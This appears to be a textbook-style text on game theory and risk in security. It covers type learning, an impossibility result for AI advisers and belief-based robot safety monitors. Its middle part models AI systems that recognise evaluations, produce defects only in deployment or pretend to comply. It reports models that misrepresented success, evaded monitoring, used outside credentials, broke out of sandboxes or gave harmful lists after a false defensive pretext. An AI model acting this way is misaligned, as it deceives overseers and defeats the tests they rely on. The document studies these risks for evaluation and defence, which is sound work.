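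The 3.8% in the table is a *tail measure* called *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over the worst part of a distribution. In the riskiest fifth of workers, half are opportunists and half are not, so the figure is (7.5% + 0.1%)/2. For a loss ξ and a level β, the formula is

CVaR_β(ξ) = min over *s* of { *s* + E[max(ξ − *s*, 0)]/(1 − β) },

and the worst fifth corresponds to β = 0.8. The analyst has to say what the "worst fifth" is a fifth *of*. If ξ were simply 1 for a leak and 0 for no leak, CVaR at β = 0.99 would be 0.84%/1% = 84%, which only restates the mean in an alarming form.

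The same decision can be best across a range of risk figures. *Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Sequential Games* (2019) recommends trying every utility and probability the attacker might plausibly have, and checking how much the defender would lose in each case by keeping the original choice. In the example, the risk varies about thirteenfold as the share of opportunists goes from 1% to 30%, but at every share in that range, convincing opportunists that the chance of detection is above 50% is better than secretly raising it to 90%.

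*Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) proposes reporting two figures for an attack on a communications network: the worst-case risk and the risk if both sides play equilibrium strategies. Reporting both is informative if the attacker is likely to understand the network well. The equilibrium figure would be little help to head office, because its main problem is that opportunists may be wrong about the software.

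### Learning an unknown distribution of types

Experience may reveal the share of opportunists, which would otherwise be a guess. In *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution*, Tao and Xu (2026) study risk-averse players who learn the distribution of types as they play. In each round, chance draws a type for every player from this distribution. The players know its general form but not its parameters, and each starts with their own prior over those parameters. They see their own types, choose their actions, and learn everyone's types at the end of the round. They then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and play again with newly drawn types.

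Tao and Xu let the players treat two kinds of risk differently. An inner risk measure ρ_al covers aleatory uncertainty about the rivals' types in the present round, and an outer measure ρ_ep covers epistemic uncertainty about the distribution itself. Each player chooses the action that minimises

ρ_ep[ρ_al(loss)].

Either measure may be a plain average, CVaR, or the *entropic* measure (1/γ) ln E[exp(γξ)], which gives large losses more weight as γ increases. A loss of 100 with a probability of 0.84% has a mean of 0.84. Its entropic risk is 1.4 for γ = 0.01 and 16 for γ = 0.05, so the result can depend more on γ than on any evidence.

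The temporary workers can show what the two layers do. Suppose head office thinks that the share of opportunists is equally likely to be 1%, 10% or 30%. For each share, it calculates either the mean risk or the average over the riskiest fifth of workers. It then either averages the three results or takes the worst:

| Inner measure, over workers | Average of the three shares | Worst of the three shares |
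|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Riskiest fifth | 3.9% | 7.5% |

Tao and Xu also analyse a simpler model in which each player first merges everything into one predictive distribution and then applies a single risk measure. Head office would then use the average share of opportunists, 13.7%. The mean risk is still 1.1%, but the figure for the riskiest fifth is 5.2%, compared with 3.9% when head office averages the three separate results. The merged calculation is quicker, but the reader can no longer tell how much of the caution comes from unlucky draws and how much from not knowing the distribution.

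The two models can give different results even if the players only take averages. A firm that finds its own costs unusually high has some reason to think that costs are high throughout the industry, and only the merged model accounts for this.

The main result says how quickly play approaches the equilibrium that the players would reach if they knew the true distribution. Let f_t be their strategies in round *t* and f* that equilibrium. For any small probability ε, once *t* is large enough, the largest difference between f_t and f* is at most

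C(ε) × (t − 1)^(−1/2)

with probability at least 1 − ε. This is the standard case, and the exponent can differ if beliefs improve at another rate or the distribution depends less smoothly on its parameters. Halving the bound takes about four times as many rounds. Both models converge at this rate, so the difference between them also disappears. The result is called a *finite-sample guarantee* because it limits the error after a finite number of rounds. But C(ε) depends on quantities that an analyst would rarely know, such as how strongly each player's loss responds to the others' actions, so it does not readily give a margin of error for round 50.

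A more basic difficulty in applying the guarantee to security is that Tao and Xu assume everyone's type becomes public after each round, but an opportunist who refrains, or who succeeds undetected, looks like anyone else. In the example, the software catches 37.5% × 80% = 30% of opportunists. If head office counted only those, it would estimate the share of opportunists at 3% instead of 10% and the total risk at 0.32% instead of 0.84%, and more years of data would not correct the mistake. Successful deterrence makes the underestimate worse, because opportunists who never attack don't appear in the records.

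The theorems also require that the players' priors and attitudes to risk be common knowledge, that types come from the same distribution in every round, and that no player plan ahead. Actions must vary continuously, as prices do in Tao and Xu's application, so the theorems don't cover a simple choice between attacking and refraining. The guarantee therefore suits firms that publish their costs after each season better than it suits a defender whose opponents conceal their type.

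### Advice that reaches both defenders and attackers

Advice can also be a safeguard. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) ask in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* whether an AI adviser can help defenders without helping attackers when it cannot tell them apart. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they said that they expected a coworker to do this to them and wanted to prepare, it listed the tactics with examples. An attacker could make the same claim to get the list.

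Their main theorem is about zero-sum games, in which the attacker wants only to hurt the defender. It says that three conditions cannot all hold:

- *Maximal helpfulness*: in every game, the advice lets the defender work out a strategy with the best guaranteed result.
- *Non-maximal harmfulness*: in at least one game, the attacker still cannot work out the corresponding best attack.
- *No situational awareness*: both sides get the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

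The proof shows how to work out the best attack from the best defence. Suppose a guard can protect one of two stores, and an unguarded attack causes the defender a loss of 1 at store A and 2 at store B. The best defence is to guard A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time, which makes the expected loss 2/3 whichever store is attacked. An attacker who learns this knows that both stores are worth attacking. To find the best mixture of attacks, the attacker only has to make the expected loss the same whichever store is guarded. If *x* is the probability of attacking A, then *x* = 2(1 − *x*), so *x* = 2/3. In a large game, the attacker uses the defence to identify which targets to consider and then solves a set of linear equations.

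Solving these equations is easier than finding the best attack from scratch, at least if a widely believed conjecture about computation is true. The theorem requires an attacker who can do the easier calculation and nothing much harder. This limit is odd because ordinary computers routinely solve both kinds of problem. Mattsson and colleagues therefore add a game in which finding the best attack means determining whether a list of numbers can be split into two halves with equal sums, which no known method can do quickly for every list. The defender's best strategy in this game reveals whether the list can be split that way.

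The theorem is also narrower than its title suggests. A defender who follows the advice still gets the best result that anyone could guarantee, however much the attacker knows. If the advice is made public, the defender loses only the benefit of the attacker's mistakes. Publication could do more damage to people who never see the advice or cannot follow it, but the model does not include them.

Other results concern facts that only the adviser knows. In one game, a defender and a rival each search one of two places for treasure and share it if both find it. A private tip to the defender raises its expected share from half to three quarters, but a public tip doesn't change it. In another game, telling both sides everything doesn't help the defender, but revealing only the facts that the defender alone can use raises its expected payoff from half to three quarters. An adviser that cannot identify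 its users can therefore sometimes still help defenders by choosing what to reveal.

A well-meaning adviser can also make the defender worse off. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker, not knowing which, makes a minor attack that leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. Now add an adviser that can publicly prove that a strong defender is strong. It always does so, because this prevents the attack and raises the payoff to 3. But the attacker then takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with a payoff of −10. The average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. Head office would face the same problem if it published its detection rate only in good years. The defender would do better if the adviser could commit in advance to saying nothing.

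Mattsson and colleagues suggest relaxing one of the three conditions. A developer can check who its users are before giving them access. The AI can also ask questions that a genuine defender would find easier to answer, although an attacker may learn to imitate the answers. Or it can give less precise advice, which would be somewhat less useful to honest users.

They also note that just knowing how common attackers are would give the adviser some situational awareness. The type formula shows how to use that share. If an answer prevents 1 unit of harm when a defender asks and causes 20 units when an attacker asks, giving it reduces expected harm as long as fewer than 1 in 21 of those asking are attackers. That share may rise once attackers hear that the AI answers such questions, so the developer has to re-estimate it after the policy changes.

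## Worked case: testing an AI system that may recognise the test

A developer usually runs tests to learn what type of AI system it has built, and assumes that the system will behave the same way in use. But a system that recognises a test could behave well only during the test, like an operator who closes the guard only for announced inspections. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*.

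*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses game theory to work out how much evaluators can infer from a clean test record when the AI might recognise the test. In this case, the AI may not know whether it is in a test, whereas the AI in Foxabbott and colleagues' example knows that it is in a test but is wrong about the test's purpose.

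### The coding assistant

A company has built a capable coding assistant and wants to be sure that it won't write code with security vulnerabilities (*defects*). The company runs 1,000 tests and, if no test shows a defect, uses the system 10,000 times. An aligned system never produces a defect, while a misaligned one aims to produce them in use. The company assigns a 50% prior probability to the system being misaligned. Kovařík and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration.

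If a misaligned system passes every test with probability *s*, then by Bayes' rule the probability of misalignment after a clean pass is *s*/(1 + *s*). The value of the tests therefore depends on *s*, which depends on how the misaligned system behaves.

### A fixed rate of defects

The simplest assumption is that a misaligned system produces a defect 1% of the time, both in tests and in use. It then passes all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. After a clean pass, the odds that the system is misaligned are below 1 in 20,000. If it is misaligned, it will cause about 100 defects in use.

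This is a failure-rate model, so it does not allow the system to react to the tests.

### A strategic system that cannot tell tests from use

Now suppose that a misaligned system chooses its own rate of defects but cannot tell whether it is in a test. It also cannot remember earlier tests. Game theorists call this *imperfect recall*, meaning that a party makes a decision without knowing which decisions it has already made. AI systems often start each task without memory of previous ones, so the assumption is less strange for them than for people.

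With imperfect recall, choosing at random can be better than any fixed plan. Suppose a system is tested once and then used once. If it always complies, it causes no defects, and if it always produces a defect, it fails the test. If it produces a defect with probability *p* each time, it passes the test and then causes a defect in use with probability (1 − *p*)*p*, which peaks at one quarter when *p* is one half.

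For 1,000 tests and 10,000 uses, Kovařík and colleagues first assume that the system gains 1 from each defect in use and nothing from complying or from staying out of use. It therefore maximises

(1 − *p*)^1000 × 10,000*p*.

A higher *p* means more defects in use but a smaller chance of passing the test. The two effects balance when 1/*p* = 1,000/(1 − *p*), so *p* = 1/1,001. At that value, the system passes about 37% of the time and then causes about 10 defects. After a clean pass, the probability of misalignment is 0.37/1.37, or 27%.

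If the number of tests doubled, the system would halve its defect rate, so it would cause 5 defects instead of 10 and still pass about 37% of the time. This assumes the system knows how many tests there are. With the original number of tests, if it believed there were only 100, it would choose a rate of 1/101 and almost certainly fail. If it believed there were 10,000, it would pass 90% of the time but cause only one defect. The system causes the most harm on average when its belief about the number of tests is correct.

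The result also depends heavily on the system's preferences. According to Kovařík and colleagues' formula, a system that values complying in use even a thousandth as much as a defect should never produce a defect. It would pass every test, so the probability of misalignment would stay at 50%, but the expected number of defects would be zero.

### A strategic system that can tell

If a misaligned system always knows whether it is in a test, it can comply in every test and produce a defect in every use. A clean test record is then no evidence about whether the system is misaligned, and the probability that it is misaligned stays at 50%.

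| Misaligned system | Chance of a clean pass | Defects in use after passing | Probability of misalignment after a clean pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate of 1% | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004% |
| Strategic, cannot tell | 37% | 10 | 27% |
| Strategic, can tell | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |

Kovařík and colleagues also consider systems that can only sometimes tell a test from real use. Most inputs reveal nothing, but a few contain something that could appear only in a test, or only in use. The tests can become useless even if such clues are very rare. If more than one use in 1,001 is recognisable as real, and no test is recognisable as a test, the system's best strategy is to comply on all other inputs. With one recognisable use in a hundred, it passes every test, however many are run, and then causes 100 defects.

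If only the tests contain clues, the tests that the system doesn't recognise can still catch it, but the recognised ones don't count. If it recognises 99% of 1,000 tests, the company has effectively run only 10. The system still passes about 37% of the time, and when it passes, it goes on to cause about 1,000 defects. An evaluator should therefore look for clues in ordinary use as well as in the tests.

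### Mixing the types

The company does not know which type of system it has built. It can assign a probability to each type and use the mixture formula from the previous section. The priors below are illustrative.

| Type | Before testing | After a clean pass | Expected defects from this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 50% | 74% | 0 |
| Fixed rate of 1% | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| Strategic, cannot tell | 20% | 11% | 1 |
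| Strategic, can tell | 10% | 15% | 1,485 |

The total is about 1,486 expected defects, nearly all from systems that can tell tests from use. That type is now more probable because the tests ruled out other types. It is still one-fifth as likely as an aligned system, because both always pass the tests.

The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the probability the company initially assigned to this type, which the tests did not check. If the company had started with 1% instead of 10%, and with 59% for aligned systems, it would have calculated about 150 defects from the same test results.

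### More tests or other evidence

Running ten times as many tests would reduce the expected number of defects from 1,486 to about 1,485. Making the tests more realistic could help far more. If the company made its tests indistinguishable from use, the 10% of systems that can tell the difference would no longer be able to, and the expected number of defects after a clean pass would fall to about 2.

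OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic by simulating real use. Its paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models suspected a test about as often in the simulations as in real use, which was not true of traditional tests. In 8 of the 11 cases where the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation also predicted the new frequency better than the previous model's record did. But the simulations have to invent the replies of any tools the model uses. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI warns that mistakes in these replies can reveal the simulation, and that a setting which seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

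The company could also look for evidence that does not depend on fooling the system. Suppose an examination of the system's internal workings had a 50% chance of exposing a system that can recognise the test, and never wrongly flagged any other type. A clean result would reduce the expected number of defects to about 803. If the chance of exposure were 90%, a clean result would reduce it to about 173. Kovařík and colleagues caution that an advanced system might know about such examinations and make them less informative too, though they think this may be harder than deceiving a standard test.

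Monitoring real use has a more dependable effect in this model. Suppose reviewers catch one defect in a hundred, and the company withdraws the system the first time they do. A misaligned system can then cause no more than 100 defects on average, however it spreads them out. The expected number of defects after a clean pass falls from 1,486 to about 16. But some of the harm happens before anyone catches it.

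Developers already combine several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and *adversarial auditing*, in which automated agents search hard for failures. According to Infobae, these audits found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task and models that removed checks blocking them.

Outside researchers can also study real use. Zhang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026). They found severe misrepresentations of success in about 2% of sessions and severe attempts to avoid monitoring in about 2%. No one had to make a test look real to obtain these rates, but they come from a mixture of systems and users, so a company could not simply adopt them for its own assistant.

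### Harms that evaluators do not recognise

All these calculations assume that the evaluator recognises every defect that appears in a test. If evaluators notice only one defect in ten, a strategic system that cannot tell tests from use can produce ten times as many defects and still pass about 37% of the time. When it passes, it causes about 100 defects in use instead of 10.

The problem is worse if evaluators never recognise a certain kind of harm. Kovařík and colleagues give the system a third option, to *pretend*, which means serving its own goals as well as it can without any risk of detection. A misaligned system then has no reason ever to comply. By the same formula as before, it will pretend every time if pretending is worth even a thousandth as much to it as defecting openly. It passes every test whether or not it can recognise one, so neither more tests nor more realistic ones will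 help. Monitoring also fails if the reviewers miss the same kind of harm.

Evaluators can overlook harm even when an automatic grader has flagged it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes testing Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, for cheating on programming tasks. The model seemed so honest that peralice at first thought the grader had flagged those cases by mistake. peralice then looked more closely and found that the model had claimed its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and that the differences mattered.

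Honest mistakes cause the opposite problem, because a well-meaning system that makes one error in every thousand tasks would also pass only about 37% of the time. If the company only had to decide between this system and a strategic one that cannot recognise the test, a clean pass would not help it tell which it had.

Kovařík and colleagues describe their models as basic illustrations and warn against applying a result in practice when its assumptions do not hold. Their example is the conclusion that enough tests can make the harm from a misaligned system as small as we like. This is true if the system can never tell tests from real use and evaluators recognise every defect, but either assumption may fail. They also discuss the objection that testing will be useless for much more capable systems and so creates a false sense of safety. They think the evidence for this is far from conclusive,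 partly because better AI may help people build better tests as well as help systems recognise tests.

### How often models recognise tests

Researchers call several different things evaluation awareness. They can ask a model whether a conversation comes from a test, count how often it raises the possibility without being asked, or look for signs of the belief in its internal activity.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic recent study of the first kind. It tested whether 12 models could tell 413 test transcripts from 333 real ones. It scored their answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newest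 model scored higher than its older ones.

These scores are well short of perfect recognition, but they don't rule out recognition that would undermine the tests. An average can hide a few cases in which the AI system is certain, and in the coding-assistant model, one recognisable use in 1,001 is enough to matter. An evaluator would need about 3,000 real uses, none of them recognisable, to be 95% confident that the share is below that, but Li and colleagues had 333.

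In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a study of *scheming*, in which a system pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. They trained OpenAI's models o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions, such as lying or sabotaging work, fell from 13.0% to 0.4% of test runs for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. The table compares these rates with some later ones.

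| System | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Mentions of being in a test | 2.3% before the training, 4.5% after |
| o4-mini | Mentions of being in a test | 0.9% before the training, 5.5% after |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal signs that it suspected a test | About 29% of transcripts |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs that such a belief affected a choice | 43% of transcripts |
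| Six models studied by OpenAI | Mentions of being in a test | 57.0–83.7% in a safety test, 4.6–23.5% in real use |

The Mythos Preview figure comes from *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the Mythos 5.2 figure from that model's *system card*, the report a developer publishes on a model's tests. On the same measure, Anthropic reported 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Infobae reports the figures for the last row.

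The rows should not be read as one rising trend, because the tests and measures differ. The last row also shows that models sometimes suspect a test when there isn't one. A misaligned system that made this mistake would behave better in deployment than one that could always tell when it was being tested.

Capability training can increase a model's awareness of being tested, even without any safety training. In an experimental run of this kind at OpenAI, the rate at which the model stated this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

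How often a model mentions being tested is only a lower limit on how often it recognises a test. According to Li and colleagues, models that do not reason in writing mention tests less than 1% of the time, but do not obviously behave as if they were unaware. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that model mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5, but further analysis suggested that it could often recognise them without saying so. Anthropic likewise says that Mythos 5's awareness is significant and "not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six smaller models with public weights and found no correspondence between what a model represents internally, what it writes and how far researchers can change its behaviour by altering the internal signal.

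### Recognising a test and acting on that belief

None of these rates can replace the 10% in the illustrative mixture, which covered only systems that recognise tests, behave differently as a result and have the goal of causing harm in use. An aligned system may recognise tests just as well and still behave the same way everywhere.

Some experiments show that a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour. In the September 2025 study, researchers added remarks such as "This might be an alignment test" to the models' written reasoning, or removed them, and the rate of covert actions changed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that when Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model became more likely to misbehave in some tests that tempted it to. For the later Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported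 only modest effects on behaviour.

A fall in misbehaviour after safety training is therefore ambiguous. A model might take fewer covert actions in a test because it has become more honest or because it has become better at recognising tests. This is why Apollo Research stresses the reason for the change. OpenAI also says that greater awareness of being tested may have affected the results of the anti-scheming training.

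Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an enclosed computing environment. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1. It also voiced more suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model. But suspicion alone probably does not explain the improvement, because Opus 5.5 did almost as well, at 3.3%, with nearly the same awareness score as Mythos 5.1.

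The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 measures how often awareness affected a choice but, as cheema points out, not whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much. An evaluator needs to know both to correct a test result.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. Infobae reports that the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six models did *worse* in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

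The explanation may be that the models misunderstood the test. Those that correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their input. The second group's failures made sense given what they believed, because heeding a warning is the wrong response if the warning is a trick.

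Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them they were being evaluated made no significant difference to their results. Naming the correct objective improved the results substantially, and naming a wrong one made them substantially worse. The experiment covered only six models and matched test cases to real ones only approximately, but it is good evidence that evaluators need to know what a model thinks a test is for, as well as whether it recognises the test.

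The results of a small experiment by peralice seem to contradict this, but they have two possible explanations. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. But the line also said that the benchmark "measures agent behaviour", which is a strong hint about its objective. Testing a line that mentioned a benchmark without saying what it measured would help to show whether the mention of a benchmark or the hint caused the drop. The work took a couple of days and used one artificial environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

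## Updating beliefs during an interaction: vehicles and robots

A self-driving car approaching someone at the roadside has only a second or two to work out what that person will do, whereas an evaluator who doubts a test result can usually take time to gather more evidence. The car must also remain able to avoid the person in the meantime. To make this possible, engineers combine a calculation of when a collision may be unavoidable with one that updates the car's beliefs about the person as they both move.

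### The worst-case calculation

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* treats the encounter as a zero-sum game. The robot tries to avoid a collision, and the other agent tries to cause one with any movement it is physically capable of. The state x contains both agents' positions and speeds. A safety margin g(x), such as the distance between them minus a required minimum, is negative in a collision. In discrete time, the value of a state is

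V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u_R of [ min over u_H of V(f(x, u_R, u_H)) ] },

where u_R and u_H are the robot's and the human's acts, and f gives the next state. V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur from x if both sides play perfectly. To find it, a computer starts with V = g and applies the equation again and again until the values stop changing. The states with V below zero form the *unsafe set*. From any other state, the robot has an act that keeps it safe whatever the human does.

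A *safety monitor* uses the result to supervise the robot's ordinary planner. The planner drives until the robot reaches the edge of the unsafe set, and then the monitor takes over.

Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s, needs 10 m to stop, is 5 m long and cannot swerve or speed up. Its last chance to stop comes 10 m before the point where someone might step into its path. If it carries on, it needs 1.5 seconds to clear that point completely. In that time, a person moving at up to 2 m/s can cover 3 m, and one moving at up to 8 m/s can cover 12 m. A monitor that allows for 8 m/s must therefore brake for anyone within 12 m of the car's path.

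On a busy street, that would mean braking almost constantly, which roboticists call the "frozen robot" problem. The calculation ignores the fact that hardly anyone at the roadside can move at 8 m/s or wants to be hit. It also ignores the chance that people will make room for the car, and that the car could learn more about them as it gets closer.

### Confidence in a model of the human

One early way to relax the worst-case assumption was to predict what the person would do and keep checking whether the prediction was accurate. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) did this for a small quadcopter flying around someone walking across a room. They assume that the person heads for a goal by the shortest route and chooses each step by the logit rule, with a precision they call β.

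Fisac and colleagues interpret a low β as a sign that the robot's model is missing something, not that the person is irrational. For example, the person may see a coffee spill that the robot cannot see. After each step the person takes, the robot updates its belief about β by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the robot considers only β = 10 and β = 0.05, and gives the first a probability of 90%. The person can walk straight ahead or take a detour that is worth 0.5 less in the robot's model. The robot then puts the chance of a detour at 5.5%. If the person takes one anyway, the probability of β = 10 falls to 11% and the predicted chance of another detour rises to 44%, so the robot now has to leave room for either path.

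Because people's behaviour changes, the method lets the belief drift between observations back towards a uniform distribution, which gives older observations less weight. The robot rejects any path with more than a 1% chance of collision. It also allows for the furthest that wind and other disturbances could push it off the path, a distance calculated in advance using reachability analysis.

The 1% limit is less strict than it sounds, because the robot calculates the chance of a collision at each moment and treats the highest value as the risk for the whole path. A path with a 0.9% chance of collision at each of three moments would pass, even though its total risk could be as high as 2.7%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this method is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to correct it.

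The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. When people walked around a spill that the robot did not know about, the robot that updated β nearly always kept a safe distance, while robots with β fixed at 10 or 0.05 came closer. When people walked to a goal missing from the model, all three robots kept similar distances, but the updating robot finished several seconds sooner. As a demonstration, the team also flew a real quadcopter around a person. The people in the replayed recordings could not react to the robot, which fits the model's assumption that people do not react to it.

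### Leaders and followers

Drivers react to each other, and a car that assumes they don't will struggle to merge. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) gave the other driver a hidden role as well as a hidden β. A *follower* takes the robot car's plan as given and responds to it, while a *leader* chooses a plan expecting the robot car to respond.

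The robot uses the last two seconds of driving to update a joint belief about the other driver's role and β. From this belief, it assigns a probability to each path the other car might take, and discards paths with a probability of 0.001 or less. It then finds the hardest braking, acceleration and steering in the remaining paths, and solves the worst-case game with those limits. If the other driver is clearly a follower who is slowing down to make room, the monitor no longer has to guard against sudden acceleration. If the driver fits neither role, the belief shifts to low values of β, every path becomes about equally likely, and the monitor goes back to using the full unsafe set.

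The table shows how often the monitor overrode the planner when the robot car merged into a simulated roundabout.

| Other driver | Worst-case monitor | Monitor with beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Plays the game as modelled | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Plays it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Distracted, keeps the controls constant | 42.1 | 41.7 |

Neither monitor allowed a collision, but there were only 20 runs for each driver. A monitor with a true collision rate of 14% would have no collisions in 20 runs about 5% of the time. A more informative test removed β, so that the robot always trusted its model, and the robot collided with the distracted driver in 25% of runs. With β but without the roles, the robot never collided, though the monitor intervened about as often as the worst-case monitor.

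Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers. The belief-based unsafe set was much smaller than the full one, and the drivers entered it less often, though they still did sometimes. Even a version of the method that knew the other driver's actual controls in advance was more cautious than real drivers. This may mean the method is still too strict, or that people accept risks that an engineer would not want to build into a car.

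### The pedestrian or the Segway rider

The roundabout monitor shrinks the unsafe set based on what the robot believes now, but does not account for what the robot will learn in the next few seconds. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes that future learning by making the robot's belief part of the state.

In their main example, a car approaches someone crossing a road, who may be on foot or on a Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle. Here is the reasoning for the car described above, with a few simplifications:

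1. **Types.** The person is a pedestrian or a Segway rider, and the car starts with a probability of 50% for each.
2. **Permitted acts.** A pedestrian can cross at up to 2 m/s in either direction. A rider can cross at up to 8 m/s, but only towards the car's path.
3. **Observation.** The car sees the person move towards its path at 1 m/s, which either type could do.
4. **Update.** Hu and colleagues use a bell curve around the middle of each type's range, which is 0 for the pedestrian and 4 m/s for the rider. If the standard deviation is 2 m/s (an illustrative figure), the observation is 2.7 times as likely for a pedestrian. The probability of a Segway falls to 27%, and a second such observation lowers it to 12%.
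5. **Changed safe set.** The designer has told the car to ignore any type with a probability below 20%. After the second observation, the car guards only against a pedestrian, so it has to brake for this person only within 3 m of its path instead of 12 m.

In general, let z = (x, b) be the physical state together with the robot's belief. U_θ(x) is the set of acts permitted to type θ, and ε_θ is the threshold for that type. The robot guards against

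Û(z) = all acts in U_θ(x) for any type θ with b(θ) ≥ ε_θ.

The equation for the value has the same form as before:

V(z) = min{ g(x), max over u_R of [ min over u_H in Û(z) of V(F(z, u_R, u_H)) ] }.

The function F updates both agents' states and the belief. The full version also requires the robot to reach its destination. A type that drops out because its probability falls below the threshold returns as soon as its probability reaches the threshold again, and the calculation allows for this in advance.

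Because the belief is part of the state, both sides can use it when choosing how to move. In step 4, someone who moves at exactly 2 m/s gives the car no information, because that speed is halfway between the two averages. An opponent who wants a collision can therefore hide their type, which is the deception in the paper's title. The car can also move in ways that help it learn the opponent's type. In one simulation, the opponent alternated between the two types' movements until the car deliberately turned left. The opponent then moved to intercept it in a direction that only a pedestrian could take, and the car turned right and passed safely.

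### What the guarantee requires

Having the true type on the list and the right limits on its acts is not enough to guarantee safety, because the robot may stop guarding against that type. Suppose a Segway rider stands still, 5 m from a car's path. In this model, riders can stand still but pedestrians do so more often, so a single observation lowers the probability of a Segway from 50% to 12%. The car stops guarding against a Segway and drives past the last point where it could brake in time. The rider then sets off at 8 m/s, which is within the assumed limits, and can be in front of the car in 0.6 seconds.

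Hu and colleagues therefore assume that, whatever the person does next, at least one type that permits it already has a probability at or above its threshold. They call this the *inference hypothesis*. If it holds at every step, a robot that starts in the safe set can always avoid collisions. The proof also requires a correct model of how both agents move, noise that stays within known bounds, and an exact solution to the equation.

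A designer who does not trust the hypothesis can set the thresholds to zero. The guarantee then depends only on the list, the limits, the physics and the exact solution, but the car again has to brake for anyone within 12 m.

Hu and colleagues compared four controllers in 1,000 simulated trials per row. The percentages are failure rates, where a failure means that the car hit the person or left the road.

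| Method and opponent | Guards against the likeliest type only | Drops unlikely types, ignores future learning | Guards against all types | *Deception Game* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, hypothesis holds | 11% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Exact, hypothesis broken | 16.4% | 3.7% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Learned, adversary obeys hypothesis | 40.7% | 31.2% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| Learned, adversary breaks hypothesis | 62.5% | 51.3% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
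| Learned, person walks to a goal with some errors | 10.3% | 6% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

The first row agrees with the theorem. The car also took 4.7 seconds, compared with 6.3 seconds for one that guarded against all types. But exact solutions are practical only for about five continuous variables. The realistic version had 18, so the researchers approximated the solution with *reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. They say that the guarantee does not cover this approximation, which had a 5.7% failure rate.

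In the fourth row, the belief-based controller relied on a false hypothesis and failed much more often than the controller that guarded against all types. The latter avoided failure mostly by making little progress, and in 84% of those trials it either failed or did not finish within ten seconds. Against the ordinary walker, the belief-based controller was both safer and far more likely to finish. A designer's choice between the two should therefore depend on how often people will do something the robot has ruled out.

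### Robots that change what people do

A robot can also change what a person wants to do. If a robot arm reaches for one of two mugs on a table, the person across from it may take the other. Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, built a controller called SLIDE that uses this influence. It predicts the person's movements from the robot's plan and solves the belief-space game with the person limited to the likely movements. The robot can then choose a plan that gets the person to move aside, as long as it can still avoid a collision if the person makes any other likely movement.

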